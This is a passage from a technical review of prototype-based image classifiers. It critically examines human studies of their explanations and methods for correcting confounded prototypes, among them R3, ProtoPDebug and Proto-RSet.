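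The retrieval question is better than a rating because it has a correct answer that depends on the model. It is a small test of simulatability, in which people predict where one prototype will match instead of which class the network will choose. But it doesn't test faithfulness, because a participant can find the beak in a new photograph by looking for a beak, even if the network's match depended on information from the rest of the bird.

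The three survey versions together covered 21 prototypes per method for each kind of question, taken from CUB, Stanford Cars and PartImageNet. That is a small sample for methods with hundreds or thousands of prototypes, so the ranking is more certain for the prototypes shown than for the methods in general. The median participant finished in 8 minutes and 42 seconds, or about 12 seconds per question, so the results describe first impressions. Those may be what matters for a casual user, but not for a doctor studying a difficult scan.

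### Predicting what the model will do

Davoodi and colleagues propose the interpretability of the decision as a third measure. Participants saw the ten strongest matches for an image, each with a number standing for its class and a confidence scaled so that the strongest match had 100 per cent. They then guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.0 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9 for TesNet, 89.9 for Deformable ProtoPNet, 85.4 for SPARROW and 48.8 for ProtoPool. The study left out ACE, which makes no decisions, and ProtoTree, whose tree doesn't fit this format.

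These are by far the highest scores in any of the human studies, but the task reveals much of the answer. If six of the ten matches carry the number 17 and the other four carry different numbers, a participant can answer 17 without looking at the birds. That answer will usually be right, because ProtoPNet adds up similarity scores in much the same way. The result shows that people can follow the last step of the calculation when they have its inputs, which they could do equally well without the pictures.

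The researchers also used only images for which the network made the same decision with its ten strongest prototypes as with all of them. This is reasonable for testing whether people can read a short explanation, but it excludes the decisions that a short explanation can't account for. On CUB, just 12 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions stayed the same with ten prototypes, and 39 per cent with 100 of its 202. ProtoPool's score of 48.8 per cent therefore applies only to the minority of its decisions that are easiest to explain. Its prototypes also belong to several classes, and participants saw three class numbers for each one, which made counting harder.

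Using fewer prototypes would shorten the explanation, but it may make the matches worse. While preparing the experiments, Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet could reach about 88 per cent accuracy on the seven kinds of animals with one prototype for each, but the regions it matched then looked very unlike the prototypes. The network can classify an image correctly as long as the right prototype is closer than the others. If a photograph of a fox has a distance of 0.9 from the fox prototype and more than 1.0 from the other six, the answer is right even though nothing in the photograph is close to the fox prototype. Davoodi and colleagues give no similarity figure, so this is only an observation, but it is consistent with the fact that training does not reward visual resemblance.

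A fairer test hides the class numbers and totals. Ma and colleagues' test of ProtoConcepts did so, and participants with ProtoPNet's explanations chose between two species at close to the rate of guessing. Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study with 33 people on CUB, based on *HIVE*'s tasks. Participants chose the true species from four candidates and also predicted the model's decision:

| Method | Chose the true species | Chose it when the model was right | Predicted the model's decision |
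|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 57.1% | 51.5% |
| GradCAM | 40.4% | 49.0% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.0% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |

Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to anticipate, but their study is too small to support this in the comparison between IsoPartFormer and ProtoViT. The reported percentages are consistent with 99 answers per method, or three per person. IsoPartFormer would then have 43 correct answers about the true species to ProtoViT's 39, and 51 about the model's decision to ProtoViT's 46. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for each difference extends about 14 percentage points on either side, so ProtoViT could easily be the better of the two. A study would need more than 2,000 answers per method to have a good chance of detecting a 4-point difference.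 The only difference reported as significant is between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02).

The pilot can rule out a very large benefit. IsoPartFormer's stated contributions match the real effect of removing a part far better than ProtoViT's do. If people could turn that accuracy directly into better predictions, a lead of 30 or 40 points would have been visible even with 33 participants. No such lead appeared, perhaps because the birds were too unfamiliar or because people paid more attention to the pictures than to the numbers beside them.

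None of the four explanations seems to have helped much when the model was wrong. Based on the percentages, the models were probably right in about half of the trials. If so, participants picked the true species in 20 to 32 per cent of the remaining trials, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This matches GradCAM's result on wrong predictions in *HIVE*.

### Raters, instructions and neat pictures

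All of these studies used participants without special knowledge of birds. This keeps them from answering from memory, but limits what they can judge. Davoodi and colleagues argue that a rater need only know what a bird is. That is enough to judge whether a patch lies on a bird, but they also asked raters whether the patch helps identify the bird. A person who can't tell a chipping sparrow from a field sparrow can't know whether a wing bar separates them, and may prefer a clear picture of a whole head where an ornithologist might choose the wing bar. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal study would use experts, or the people who would use the system in practice.

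The instructions can also determine the outcome. Under Davoodi and colleagues' definition of a good patch, a prototype that shows dry grass fails, even if the network does rely on grass and the picture shows this accurately. Participants had to answer seven practice pairs exactly as the researchers expected before joining the study, and the researchers used two of every ten later pairs to check that they still did. These checks exclude people who click at random, but they also select people who share the researchers' idea of a good prototype, so the 95.2 per cent for TesNet partly measures agreement with that idea. A network trained to predict such ratings would learn to favour the same pictures.

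ProtoTree illustrates that prototypes can look good yet be of little use to people. In a study by Davoodi and colleagues, people judged 89.6 per cent of its prototypes to be good. In *HIVE*, people looking at ProtoTree's explanations accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. The comparison is loose because the two studies trained ProtoTree with different backbones and displayed it differently, but the backbone alone seems unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

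Simplified displays affect all of these results. Participants in *HIVE* saw the matches for at most four of the 200 species, and in the ProtoTree distinction task they made two decisions in a tree that can require ten. Pilot studies had shown that the complete explanations overwhelmed people. The scores therefore apply to explanations that the researchers had shortened, and the full versions would probably score worse.

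### Automatic scores and people's answers

Automatic scores could replace most human studies if they predicted how well people understand an explanation. Kim and colleagues tested this only for GradCAM, using three measures of how well a heatmap fits the object: whether its peak falls on the object, how much of its total activation does, and how much the marked area overlaps the object. The second is close to the weighted form of activation precision. None of the three had a meaningful relationship with people's answers, and in the agreement task the correlation with participants' confidence was near zero. For the distinction task, the supplementary material suggests this may be because heatmaps for wrong species fall on the bird almost as well as those for the right one.

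For prototype networks, the published averages allow a rough comparison. Five networks appear both in Huang and colleagues' table of consistency scores and in the study by Davoodi and colleagues:

| Network | Consistency score | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 54.8% | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 46.6% | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 38.7% | 61.1% | 31.7% |
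| ProtoPNet | 24.2% | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 16.9% | 89.6% | 35.0% |

The rank correlation between consistency and the share of good prototypes is zero. TesNet leads on both, but ProtoTree has the lowest consistency and the second-highest share of good prototypes. The correlation between consistency and the share of similar matches is 0.5, which can easily occur by chance with only five networks. The two studies also used different backbones and datasets. Even without these differences, there is no reason to expect consistency to agree with the share of good prototypes, because a prototype that looks good in one picture can match a different part in every new photograph.

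In the retrieval test in *DisParQ*, people were most successful at finding the right region with DisParQ, followed by PIP-Net and then CFM. Purity on CUB ranks the three methods in the same order, but on PartImageNet a different consistency measure, taken from CFM's developers, ranks CFM above PIP-Net. A score that ranked three methods at random would match the human order one time in six.

In the pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues, IsoPartFormer ranked first on consistency, on faithfulness and in the tests with participants. But participants did worse with PDiscoFormer's explanations than with ProtoViT's on every task, even though PDiscoFormer scored well above ProtoViT on both automatic measures.

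## Correcting prototypes with a model of human ratings

Researchers can also use people's ratings to change a network's prototypes. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of ProtoPNet's heatmaps and trained a second network to predict them. They call this network a reward model, a term from training language models on human preferences. Its predictions determine which prototypes to move or replace. The method is called R3, after the three steps in the title, and the corrected classifier is R3-ProtoPNet.

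Li and colleagues criticized ProtoPNet because some of its prototypes respond to the background and some match different parts of the bird in different photographs, such as the head in one and the wing in another. The ratings they collected deal mainly with the background problem.

### From ratings to a reward

Mechanical Turk workers saw a CUB photograph with one prototype's heatmap laid over it. They didn't see the training patch behind the prototype, so they could not judge whether the two regions looked alike. Under Li and colleagues' rubric, they first estimated how much of the highlighted region lay on the bird:

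| Share of the highlighted region on the bird | Base score |
|---|---|
| More than 80% | 5 |
| 50 to 80% | 4 |
| 20 to 50% | 3 |
| Up to 20% | 2 |
| None | 1 |

Raters could then add or subtract one point, depending on how meaningful or characteristic the highlighted body part was. A region with 60 per cent of its area on a bird would start at 4. A rater might raise the score to 5 if the region showed a distinctive red crown, or lower it to 3 if it showed a plain belly.

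Li and colleagues chose a strict rule because ratings on a scale can vary a good deal between people. The rule reduces this variation partly by telling workers what to prefer, so the ratings measure how well a heatmap follows the rubric more than what the workers would have preferred on their own.

Six workers scored each of 700 combinations of photograph and heatmap, and the average of their scores was its rating. Li and colleagues used 500 of these ratings for training. They paired the rated heatmaps and recorded which one in each pair had the higher rating, producing 49,125 comparisons.

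The reward model passes the photograph through one ResNet-50 and the heatmap through another, then combines their outputs into a reward r between 0 and 1. Training fits the rewards to the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

For example, if the reward is 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, the probability is about 62 per cent. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the heatmap with the higher human rating.

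The reward model gave the higher reward to the higher-rated heatmap in 90.09 per cent of the 13,831 test comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure is less certain than it would be if the comparisons were independent. If they all came from the remaining 200 ratings, each rated heatmap appeared in about 138 comparisons, so a few badly scored heatmaps could cause many of the errors.

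Much of that accuracy could come from detecting how much of the heatmap overlaps the bird. On CUB, a program could calculate the rubric's base score from the birds' outlines, so only the one-point adjustment needs a human rater. Human ratings would be more valuable on a dataset without outlines.

### Reweighing, reselection and retraining

R3 calculates each prototype's average reward over the training photographs of its species. It leaves prototypes with a high average unchanged, reweighs those with a moderate average, and reselects those with a very low average. Li and colleagues set the thresholds separately for each network. In an earlier version of the paper, the thresholds for VGG-19 with ten prototypes per species were 0.40 for reweighing and 0.25 for reselection.

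Reweighing moves a prototype towards patches in photographs where its heatmap earns a high reward. It maximises

objective = Σᵢ rᵢ / (λ · dᵢ² + 1)

The sum runs over the training photographs of the prototype's species. Here rᵢ is the reward for the prototype's heatmap on photograph i, and dᵢ² is the squared distance between the prototype and the nearest patch in that photograph. The constant λ enlarges the distances, which are otherwise close to zero, and Li and colleagues got the best results with λ = 100.

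Suppose a prototype lies halfway between two patches, at a squared distance of 0.01 from each. One patch comes from a photograph with a reward of 0.9, the other from a photograph with a reward of 0.1:

| Position of the prototype | High-reward term | Low-reward term | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the patches | 0.9/2 = 0.45 | 0.1/2 = 0.05 | 0.50 |
| On the high-reward patch | 0.9/1 = 0.90 | 0.1/5 = 0.02 | 0.92 |
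| On the low-reward patch | 0.9/5 = 0.18 | 0.1/1 = 0.10 | 0.28 |

The prototype therefore moves towards the high-reward patch. But reweighing makes only local changes. If a prototype matches the background, its nearest patches in other photographs will be background too, so it will have no high-reward patch nearby to move towards.

Reselection gives such a prototype a fresh start:

1. Choose a random patch from a random training photograph of the species.
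2. Put the patch's vector in the prototype's place and calculate the new average reward.
3. Accept the patch if this average exceeds an acceptance threshold and no other prototype uses the same patch.
4. Otherwise, try another patch.

A prototype is also reselected if it has the same patch as another prototype of its species. Li and colleagues considered searching for the patches with the highest rewards, but choosing patches at random was faster and gave more varied prototypes.

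Reweighing and reselection change only the prototypes, so the backbone and class weights no longer suit them. The last step, retraining, adjusts the whole network again with ProtoPNet's original training objective. This objective does not include the reward, so retraining does not directly keep the prototypes where the reward model gave them higher scores.

The earlier version reports that, on a single A100 graphics processor, the original training took about 10 hours, reweighing and reselection about 90 minutes, and retraining about 3 hours. R3 is therefore faster than training a new network, not counting the time needed to collect ratings.

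### Results on birds

Li and colleagues measured accuracy, average reward and activation precision on CUB's test photographs. They used the weighted form of activation precision. These are the averages over the ProtoPNets they corrected:

| Measure | Before R3 | After R3 | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 27.66% |
| Activation precision | 73.22% | 86.83% | 13.61 points | 18.59% |

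The reward improved more in relative terms, but relative gains depend on the starting values. Activation precision rose by 18.59 per cent relative to its starting value. It is equally valid to measure the same change by the share of activation outside the bird, which fell from 26.78 to 13.17 per cent, a relative drop of 51 per cent. The absolute figures are therefore more informative.

With VGG-19 and ten prototypes per species, reweighing and reselection raised the reward model's average score for the prototypes from 0.46 to 0.64 but lowered the network's accuracy from 77.58 to 50.41 per cent.

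The earlier version of the paper has somewhat different figures, but the same pattern appears in all six of its networks. Each cell below shows the value before R3, after reweighing and reselection, and after retraining:

| Network (prototypes per species) | Accuracy, % | Average reward | Activation precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (5) | 73.4 → 62.5 → 75.5 | 0.58 → 0.67 → 0.71 | 56.3 → 66.3 → 70.3 |
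| VGG-19 (10) | 73.8 → 47.6 → 75.3 | 0.41 → 0.64 → 0.65 | 50.1 → 70.3 → 68.4 |
| ResNet-34 (10) | 77.8 → 53.4 → 78.8 | 0.39 → 0.50 → 0.48 | 32.0 → 52.9 → 59.2 |
| ResNet-50 (10) | 76.5 → 59.1 → 76.8 | 0.32 → 0.47 → 0.45 | 38.7 → 46.3 → 55.5 |
| DenseNet-121 (10) | 75.6 → 52.3 → 77.1 | 0.48 → 0.54 → 0.58 | 36.5 → 62.9 → 66.7 |
| DenseNet-161 (10) | 78.2 → 68.8 → 78.0 | 0.43 → 0.57 → 0.54 | 45.5 → 60.9 → 60.4 |

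The size of the reward gain poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. DenseNet-121 gained only 0.06 in reward in the middle stage and lost 23 points of accuracy, while DenseNet-161 gained 0.14 and lost less than 10. A prototype that people would rate highly can be of little use to the network at that point.

The preferred prototypes evidently kept a good deal of information about the bird species, despite the drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the new prototypes and the rest of the network, and retraining reversed it. When they combined four of the networks at the middle stage, the combination was 76.3 per cent accurate, although the individual networks' accuracies ranged from 47.6 to 68.8 per cent.

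After retraining, five of the six networks were 0.2 to 2.2 points more accurate than before R3, and DenseNet-161 was 0.2 points less accurate. Rewards fell during retraining in three networks, by at most 0.03. Retraining therefore didn't undo the higher rewards, but it can change what a prototype responds to without moving its heatmap off the bird.

### Cars, other networks and fewer ratings

For Stanford Cars, Li and colleagues trained a new reward model. They left out activation precision because the dataset has no detailed outlines of the cars. Accuracy again appears at three stages:

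| Network (prototypes per class) | Accuracy, % | Average reward, before → after R3 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (5) | 85.1 → 69.6 → 86.8 | 0.78 → 0.92 |
| VGG-19 (10) | 87.3 → 66.1 → 88.7 | 0.73 → 0.87 |
| ResNet-34 (10) | 85.6 → 58.7 → 87.2 | 0.69 → 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 (10) | 85.3 → 62.7 → 87.3 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
| DenseNet-121 (10) | 86.0 → 63.5 → 86.6 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| DenseNet-161 (10) | 88.2 → 60.8 → 89.5 | 0.72 → 0.84 |
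| All six combined | 90.4 → 73.4 → 91.6 | – |

All six networks ended up 0.6 to 2.0 points more accurate, although their accuracy dropped sharply along the way. The average reward rose from 0.72 to 0.86. This absolute gain of 0.14 is slightly larger than the gain on CUB, but the relative gain is smaller, at about 19 per cent compared with 27.66 per cent. Even the absolute gains aren't strictly comparable, because the two reward models have different scales.

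Li and colleagues also applied R3 to two other kinds of network on CUB. ProtoPFormer has global prototypes for the whole object and local ones for details. The other network was ProtoPNet with Huang and colleagues' feature alignment and score aggregation modules. The table shows values before and after R3:

| Network | Accuracy | Average reward | Activation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPFormer, global prototypes | 84.27% → 85.31% | 0.55 → 0.68 | 83.48% → 87.43% |
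| ProtoPFormer, local prototypes | same network | 0.59 → 0.70 | 86.63% → 89.36% |
| ProtoPNet with both modules | 85.03% → 85.82% | 0.68 → 0.74 | 89.21% → 92.88% |

Activation precision rose by only 2.7 to 4.0 points in these networks, probably because most of their activation was already on the bird. Accuracy still dropped to about 72 or 73 per cent before retraining.

The gains in accuracy have a possible alternative explanation. Retraining gave each network 20 more epochs, or passes through the training data, and the extra training might have improved it even without better prototypes. An experiment with fewer ratings helps to test this, because every version went through the same kind of retraining:

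| Ratings used | Reward model's accuracy | Accuracy of the combined R3-ProtoPNets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.50% | 77.69% |
| 200 | 77.34% | 80.15% |
| 300 | 83.27% | 83.06% |
| 400 | 88.67% | 84.03% |
| 500 | 90.09% | 84.37% |

R3 began to improve on the original ProtoPNets at 300 ratings. Accuracy was 6.7 points higher with 500 ratings than with 100, a difference that extra training alone should not produce. A poor reward model seems to do damage that retraining can't repair. It is less clear how much a good reward model helps, since part of the 6.7 points may come from avoiding this damage. Retraining the original ProtoPNet for the same 20 epochs would separate the two effects.

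The last 100 ratings added only 0.34 points to accuracy, which suggests that collecting more ratings of the same kind would barely improve it.

### Scoring a correction with its own training signal

Li and colleagues use the reward model both to correct the prototypes and to measure the improvement. They treat its predictions as a measure of prototype quality because it ranks held-out heatmaps so well. But they report no new human ratings of the corrected prototypes, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.60 shows that the reward model scores the new heatmaps higher, and we can only infer that people would too.

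Some rise in reward is almost guaranteed, because reselection tries patches until the reward model gives one a high enough score. Measuring the reward on test photographs, which are new to the classifier, guards against prototypes that earn high rewards only on the training photographs, but not against mistakes in the reward model, because the same model scores both sets.

Selection can also make a fairly accurate reward model unreliable, because its accuracy on an ordinary sample of heatmaps may not carry over to heatmaps chosen for their high rewards. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of every 100 randomly chosen patches would make good prototypes, and that the model accepts 9 of those 10 but also 9 of the 90 bad ones. It classifies 90 per cent of the patches correctly, yet half of those it accepts are bad. The published figure of 90.09 per cent is for ranking pairs, not for accepting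 patches.

The corrected heatmaps are also less like the ones the reward model learned from. The workers rated heatmaps from before the correction, many of which fell on the background. R3 removes many obvious failures, so the remaining differences may be subtler than most of those in the reward model's test.

Another problem is that percentage gains in reward depend on an arbitrary zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any predicted preference. If every reward were 0.2 lower, the reward on CUB would rise from 0.27 to 0.40, a relative gain of 48 per cent instead of 27.66.

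The formula implies that people would prefer a heatmap with a reward of 0.60 to one with a reward of 0.47 with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.13), or about 53 per cent. Li and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated here from their printed training loss. The improvement looks far smaller in these terms than it does as a relative gain of 27.66 per cent.

However, the 53 per cent figure probably understates the improvement. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the formula cannot give a preference above 73 per cent, even for a perfect heatmap over one that misses the bird completely. The model still ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly, so its ranking is much better than its probabilities suggest. None of these percentages measures how many people would choose the corrected heatmap.

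Six workers could each rate 200 heatmaps from before the correction and 200 from after it, in random order and without knowing which were which. This would take 2,400 ratings, fewer than the 4,200 required for the original 700 combinations.

### How independent activation precision is

Activation precision also rose, by 13.61 points. It is measured against the labelled outlines of the birds, so the reward model's mistakes alone can't inflate it. If reselection had exploited a tendency to reward heatmaps on tree bark, for example, activation precision should have fallen. The rise is good evidence that the heatmaps now cover the birds better.

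The rise in activation precision is weaker evidence that the explanations improved in any other way, because the rubric also rewards overlap with the bird. R3 therefore optimises something close to activation precision, so a rise is expected.

The published figures suggest that the two measures are nearly interchangeable. The averages for ProtoPNet and the results for the other two networks provide eight pairs of values, four from before R3 and four from after it. In order of activation precision, they are:

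| Activation precision | Average reward | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 73.22% | 0.47 | ProtoPNet, before |
| 83.48% | 0.55 | ProtoPFormer global, before |
| 86.63% | 0.59 | ProtoPFormer local, before |
| 86.83% | 0.60 | ProtoPNet, after |
| 87.43% | 0.68 | ProtoPFormer global, after |
| 89.21% | 0.68 | ProtoPNet with both modules, before |
| 89.36% | 0.70 | ProtoPFormer local, after |
| 92.88% | 0.74 | ProtoPNet with both modules, after |

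The rewards rise in the same order, apart from one tie. In the earlier version, the rank correlation between the two measures across the six networks was 0.49 before R3, 0.89 after reweighing and reselection, and 1.00 after retraining. These are small samples of averages, so the two measures may agree less on individual prototypes. But the results give little sign that the reward captures much about a network's prototypes beyond how well their heatmaps cover the bird.

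Activation precision also depends on how researchers calculate it. In the earlier version of the paper, the uncorrected ProtoPNets averaged 43.18 per cent and the corrected ones 63.41 per cent, a relative gain of 46.85 per cent. The uncorrected average is 30 points higher in the conference version, a bigger difference than R3 produced in either version. Comparing the corrected networks in the earlier version with the uncorrected ones in the conference version would therefore wrongly suggest that R3 made the prototypes worse. R3 increased activation precision in both versions, and that result is safer to rely on than the size of the increase.

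### Faithfulness after the correction

Accuracy, reward and activation precision don't show whether the marked region produces the similarity score. Li and colleagues didn't run a leakage test or a deletion test, and the workers' ratings of the pictures can't replace either test.

In the example of the sparrow in dry grass, workers would give an accurate heatmap of the grass a 1, and R3 would replace the prototype with a patch from the sparrow's head. But grass would still predict the species in the training photographs, and the receptive field of the head's position may include the grass. Retraining could therefore teach the network to encode information about the grass in the features at that position.

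The new heatmap would then mark the head, and the rating would rise from 1 to 5 along with activation precision, even though the network still relied on the grass. No experiment shows that this happens in R3-ProtoPNet, but the concern is realistic. Tomczyk and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning made their classifier use more evidence from outside each part when nothing in its design prevented this.

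The correction could equally make the network rely less on the grass, since no prototype matches it directly any more. The results are compatible with Li and colleagues' conclusion that R3 reduces dependence on features such as the background. To establish this, they would have to test both the original and corrected networks on the same birds against different backgrounds and compare how much accuracy each loses.

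Inaccurate heatmaps could also cause R3 to make mistakes by exaggerating the role of the background, as Xu-Darme and colleagues found with ProtoTree. If this explains some of ProtoPNet's low ratings, R3 may discard prototypes that were already responding to the bird, and it would be better to redraw the heatmaps.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are a poor measure of consistency. Each worker judged one heatmap on one photograph, so a prototype that marks the head in one image and the tail in the next could be rated 5 both times. Li and colleagues suggest collecting ratings of several images at once. Huang and colleagues' consistency score would have been a natural check, especially for the network that included Huang and colleagues' modules, but the results for that network cover only accuracy, reward and activation precision.

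Another acknowledged weakness is that several high-reward prototypes of a species can end up on the same part of the bird, because reselection excludes only identical patches. Two neighbouring patches on the head would both pass, and the user would see much the same evidence twice.

Li and colleagues also worry that a reward model might penalise features, such as textures, that help the network but confuse people. Their rubric limits this risk for patterns on the bird, since an unfamiliar texture can lose only one point for being hard to interpret, but it does not limit the risk for useful evidence outside the bird.

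In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) describe R3 and ProtoPDebug as two earlier ways to build human feedback into ProtoPNets. They object that neither guarantees that a correction will preserve accuracy or meet the user's demands. Their experiments compare their own method with ProtoPDebug and three simpler ways of removing prototypes, but not with R3.

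## Correcting prototypes by removing, splitting or replacing them

People can also correct individual prototypes directly, without first training a model of human ratings. The simplest way is to switch off a bad prototype. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) did this in classifiers for bone fractures and skin cancer, whose prototypes had exposed problems such as unwanted text in X-rays.

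In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) describe two ways deleting a prototype can fail. If training continues afterwards, another prototype can learn the same confounder. If only the class weights adapt, the remaining prototypes may be too poor to classify with, because training does little to make a network learn other features once it has found an easy confounder. In one of their ProtoPNets, trained on bird photographs with added coloured squares, both prototypes of a species matched the square. When they added a penalty to keep the prototypes apart, one still matched the square and the other matched nothing useful.

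### Forbidding a match with ProtoPDebug

Bontempelli and colleagues therefore developed ProtoPDebug, which remembers what people reject and penalises any prototype that returns to it. They presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. A round of correction works as follows:

1. For each prototype, show a person the training images that match it most strongly, with the matching region marked.
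2. If a region looks like a confounder, cut it out and add its feature vector to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all of them.
3. If a region looks especially good, add its vector to a list of patches to keep.
4. Train the network further with two extra penalties, then start a new round. Stop when nobody finds a confounder.

The two penalties, or losses, are

forgetting loss = (1/C) Σ over classes of max act(p, f)

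remembering loss = −(1/C) Σ over classes of min act(p, v)

Here C is the number of classes, p is a prototype of the class, f is a forbidden patch, v is a patch to keep, and act is ProtoPNet's similarity. For each class, the forgetting loss counts only the strongest match between a prototype and a forbidden patch, and the remembering loss counts only the weakest match between a prototype and a patch to keep.

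In the bird experiments, the forgetting loss had a weight of 100. Its ε was 10⁻⁸, which gave an exact match with a forbidden patch a similarity of about 18.4. In a network with five species, one such match adds 100 × 18.4/5, or 368, to the training objective. Guessing among the five species adds only about 1.6 to the usual misclassification penalty, so training pushes the network very strongly away from the forbidden patch.

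### Planted squares and natural backgrounds

The first experiment used five CUB species. Bontempelli and colleagues added a coloured square to the training photographs of three of them, using a different colour for each species and a random position in each photograph. The test photographs had no squares. At the start of training, ProtoPDebug received three example squares, one of each colour.

ProtoPDebug matched the test performance of a ProtoPNet trained on the same photographs without squares. An ordinary ProtoPNet trained with the squares did much worse. IAIA-BL, which penalises prototypes for activating on pixels that people have marked as irrelevant, also did worse than the ProtoPNet trained without squares, even though it had a marked outline for every training image. These results are good evidence that the feedback to ProtoPDebug worked, because they include both a network trained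 without feedback and one trained without the squares. However, ProtoPDebug occasionally learned to match water, which the feedback had not covered.

The second experiment looked for confounders that occur naturally. Bontempelli and colleagues pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species and compared ProtoPNets trained with and without backgrounds. They kept the 20 species for which training with backgrounds hurt performance on these images the most, and corrected the prototypes of the worst five.

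Ten new participants from the Prolific platform judged the prototypes in each round. They decided whether a marked patch covered some part of the bird or only background, and a patch became forbidden if at least 80 per cent of them chose background. After two rounds of corrections, they accepted every prototype. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of a species' photographs that the network finds with the share of its predictions of that species that are right. It also gives activation precision, in the weighted form, for each species' two prototypes:

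| Species | F1, before → after | First prototype's precision | Second prototype's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.75 → 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.94 | 0.48 → 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 → 0.93 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 0.93 → 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 → 0.52 | 0.79 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.85 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.89 |

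The average F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69. The paper reports that average activation precision rose from 0.68 to 0.90, but the ten values before correction average 0.72, so the gain seems to be 18 points instead of 22. For the seaside sparrow, precision rose by 16 points but F1 by only 0.01, so moving the heatmaps onto the bird barely improved classification. In four of the five species, the two corrected prototypes have the same precision to two decimal places. They may have become near copies of each other, since nothing in the training objective keeps them apart.

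The size of the gain in F1 is uncertain. In the paper's first version, Bontempelli and colleagues started from a network with the same scores as in the later version but reached an average F1 of only 0.62. The flycatcher's F1 rose to 0.40 in the first version and 0.64 in the later one. No control network received the same extra training without feedback. Some improvement was also likely by chance, because the five species were chosen for their poor performance, which may have been partly bad luck in one training run.

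Participants agreed with one another 96 per cent of the time and took about six seconds per image, so the task seems to have been easy, though they could earn a bonus for agreeing with the others. The task was also lenient, because a patch that showed mostly branch could pass if it included some of the bird.

Bontempelli and colleagues also switched off projection, a step that pulled prototypes towards confounders and put the ordinary ProtoPNet at a disadvantage. The corrected network therefore loses the exact link between each prototype and a training patch.

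### Chest X-rays

In a third experiment, members of the laboratory corrected a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They rejected only obvious confounders, such as areas outside the body. The test X-rays came from different collections than the training X-rays, so a network that relied on quirks of the training data should do badly. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after three rounds of corrections. Without the remembering loss in the last two rounds, F1 ended at 0.40.

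The test set had 1,147 negative and 597 positive X-rays. If the scores are averages over the two classes, as in the experiment with squares, labelling every X-ray positive would give 0.26 and labelling every one negative would give 0.40. The original network may therefore have learned almost nothing that carried over to new hospitals, which fits the paper's observation that it predicted COVID-19 too often. The corrected network scored higher than both of these simple rules, but still not high enough to be useful in a clinic.

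### Choosing among equally accurate models with Proto-RSet

Donnelly and colleagues avoid retraining. Many models can fit the same data almost equally well, and researchers call the set of all such models a Rashomon set. If the set contains a model that doesn't use the rejected prototype, the user can switch to it.

Finding every good neural network is impossible in practice, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the backbone and prototypes of one trained ProtoPNet and varies only the class weights. It also lets each prototype count only towards its own class. For 200 species with ten prototypes each, this restriction reduces the memory needed by a factor of 40,000. The set then consists of all weights w for which

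½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L*

Here w* is the best set of weights, L* is its training loss, and θ is the highest loss the user will tolerate, usually 10 per cent above L*. The matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. The formula approximates the true loss, and the weights that satisfy it form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each prototype. Removing a prototype means keeping only the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. If the slice is empty, Proto-RSet warns the user that the model needs the prototype.

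In an invented example, two prototypes have weights of 3 and 2, L* is 0.30 and θ is 0.33, so the loss may rise by 0.03. H has 0.010 on its diagonal and 0.008 elsewhere, which means the two prototypes carry similar information. Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second at 2 raises the loss by 0.045, which is more than allowed. Setting the first weight to zero and raising the second to 4.4 increases the loss by only about 0.016, so the first prototype can be removed with this adjustment.

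Such shifts happen in trained networks. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one least auklet prototype, another prototype's weight rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

Proto-RSet took less than 20 minutes to compute in all 18 combinations of dataset and backbone tested. Removing a prototype then took a few seconds at most, and test accuracy held steady as up to 100 prototypes were removed at random. If users want changes that the set doesn't allow, the method can draw new candidate prototypes from random training patches and compute a larger set.

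### The user study with coloured patches

Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species in CUB and trained a ProtoPNet with 1,509 prototypes. They judged 27 of these to be clearly confounded. People recruited on Prolific then removed every prototype that they thought focused entirely on a square. Donnelly and colleagues analysed 31 of the 51 people who finished, excluding anyone who found two or fewer of the 27 confounded prototypes or removed more than two prototypes that came from photographs without squares.

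The 31 participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes and took 33.6 minutes. Donnelly and colleagues then gave each person's choices to three other methods. Accuracy is on validation photographs without squares, and the ± figures are standard deviations:

| Method | Computing time, minutes | Change in accuracy, points |
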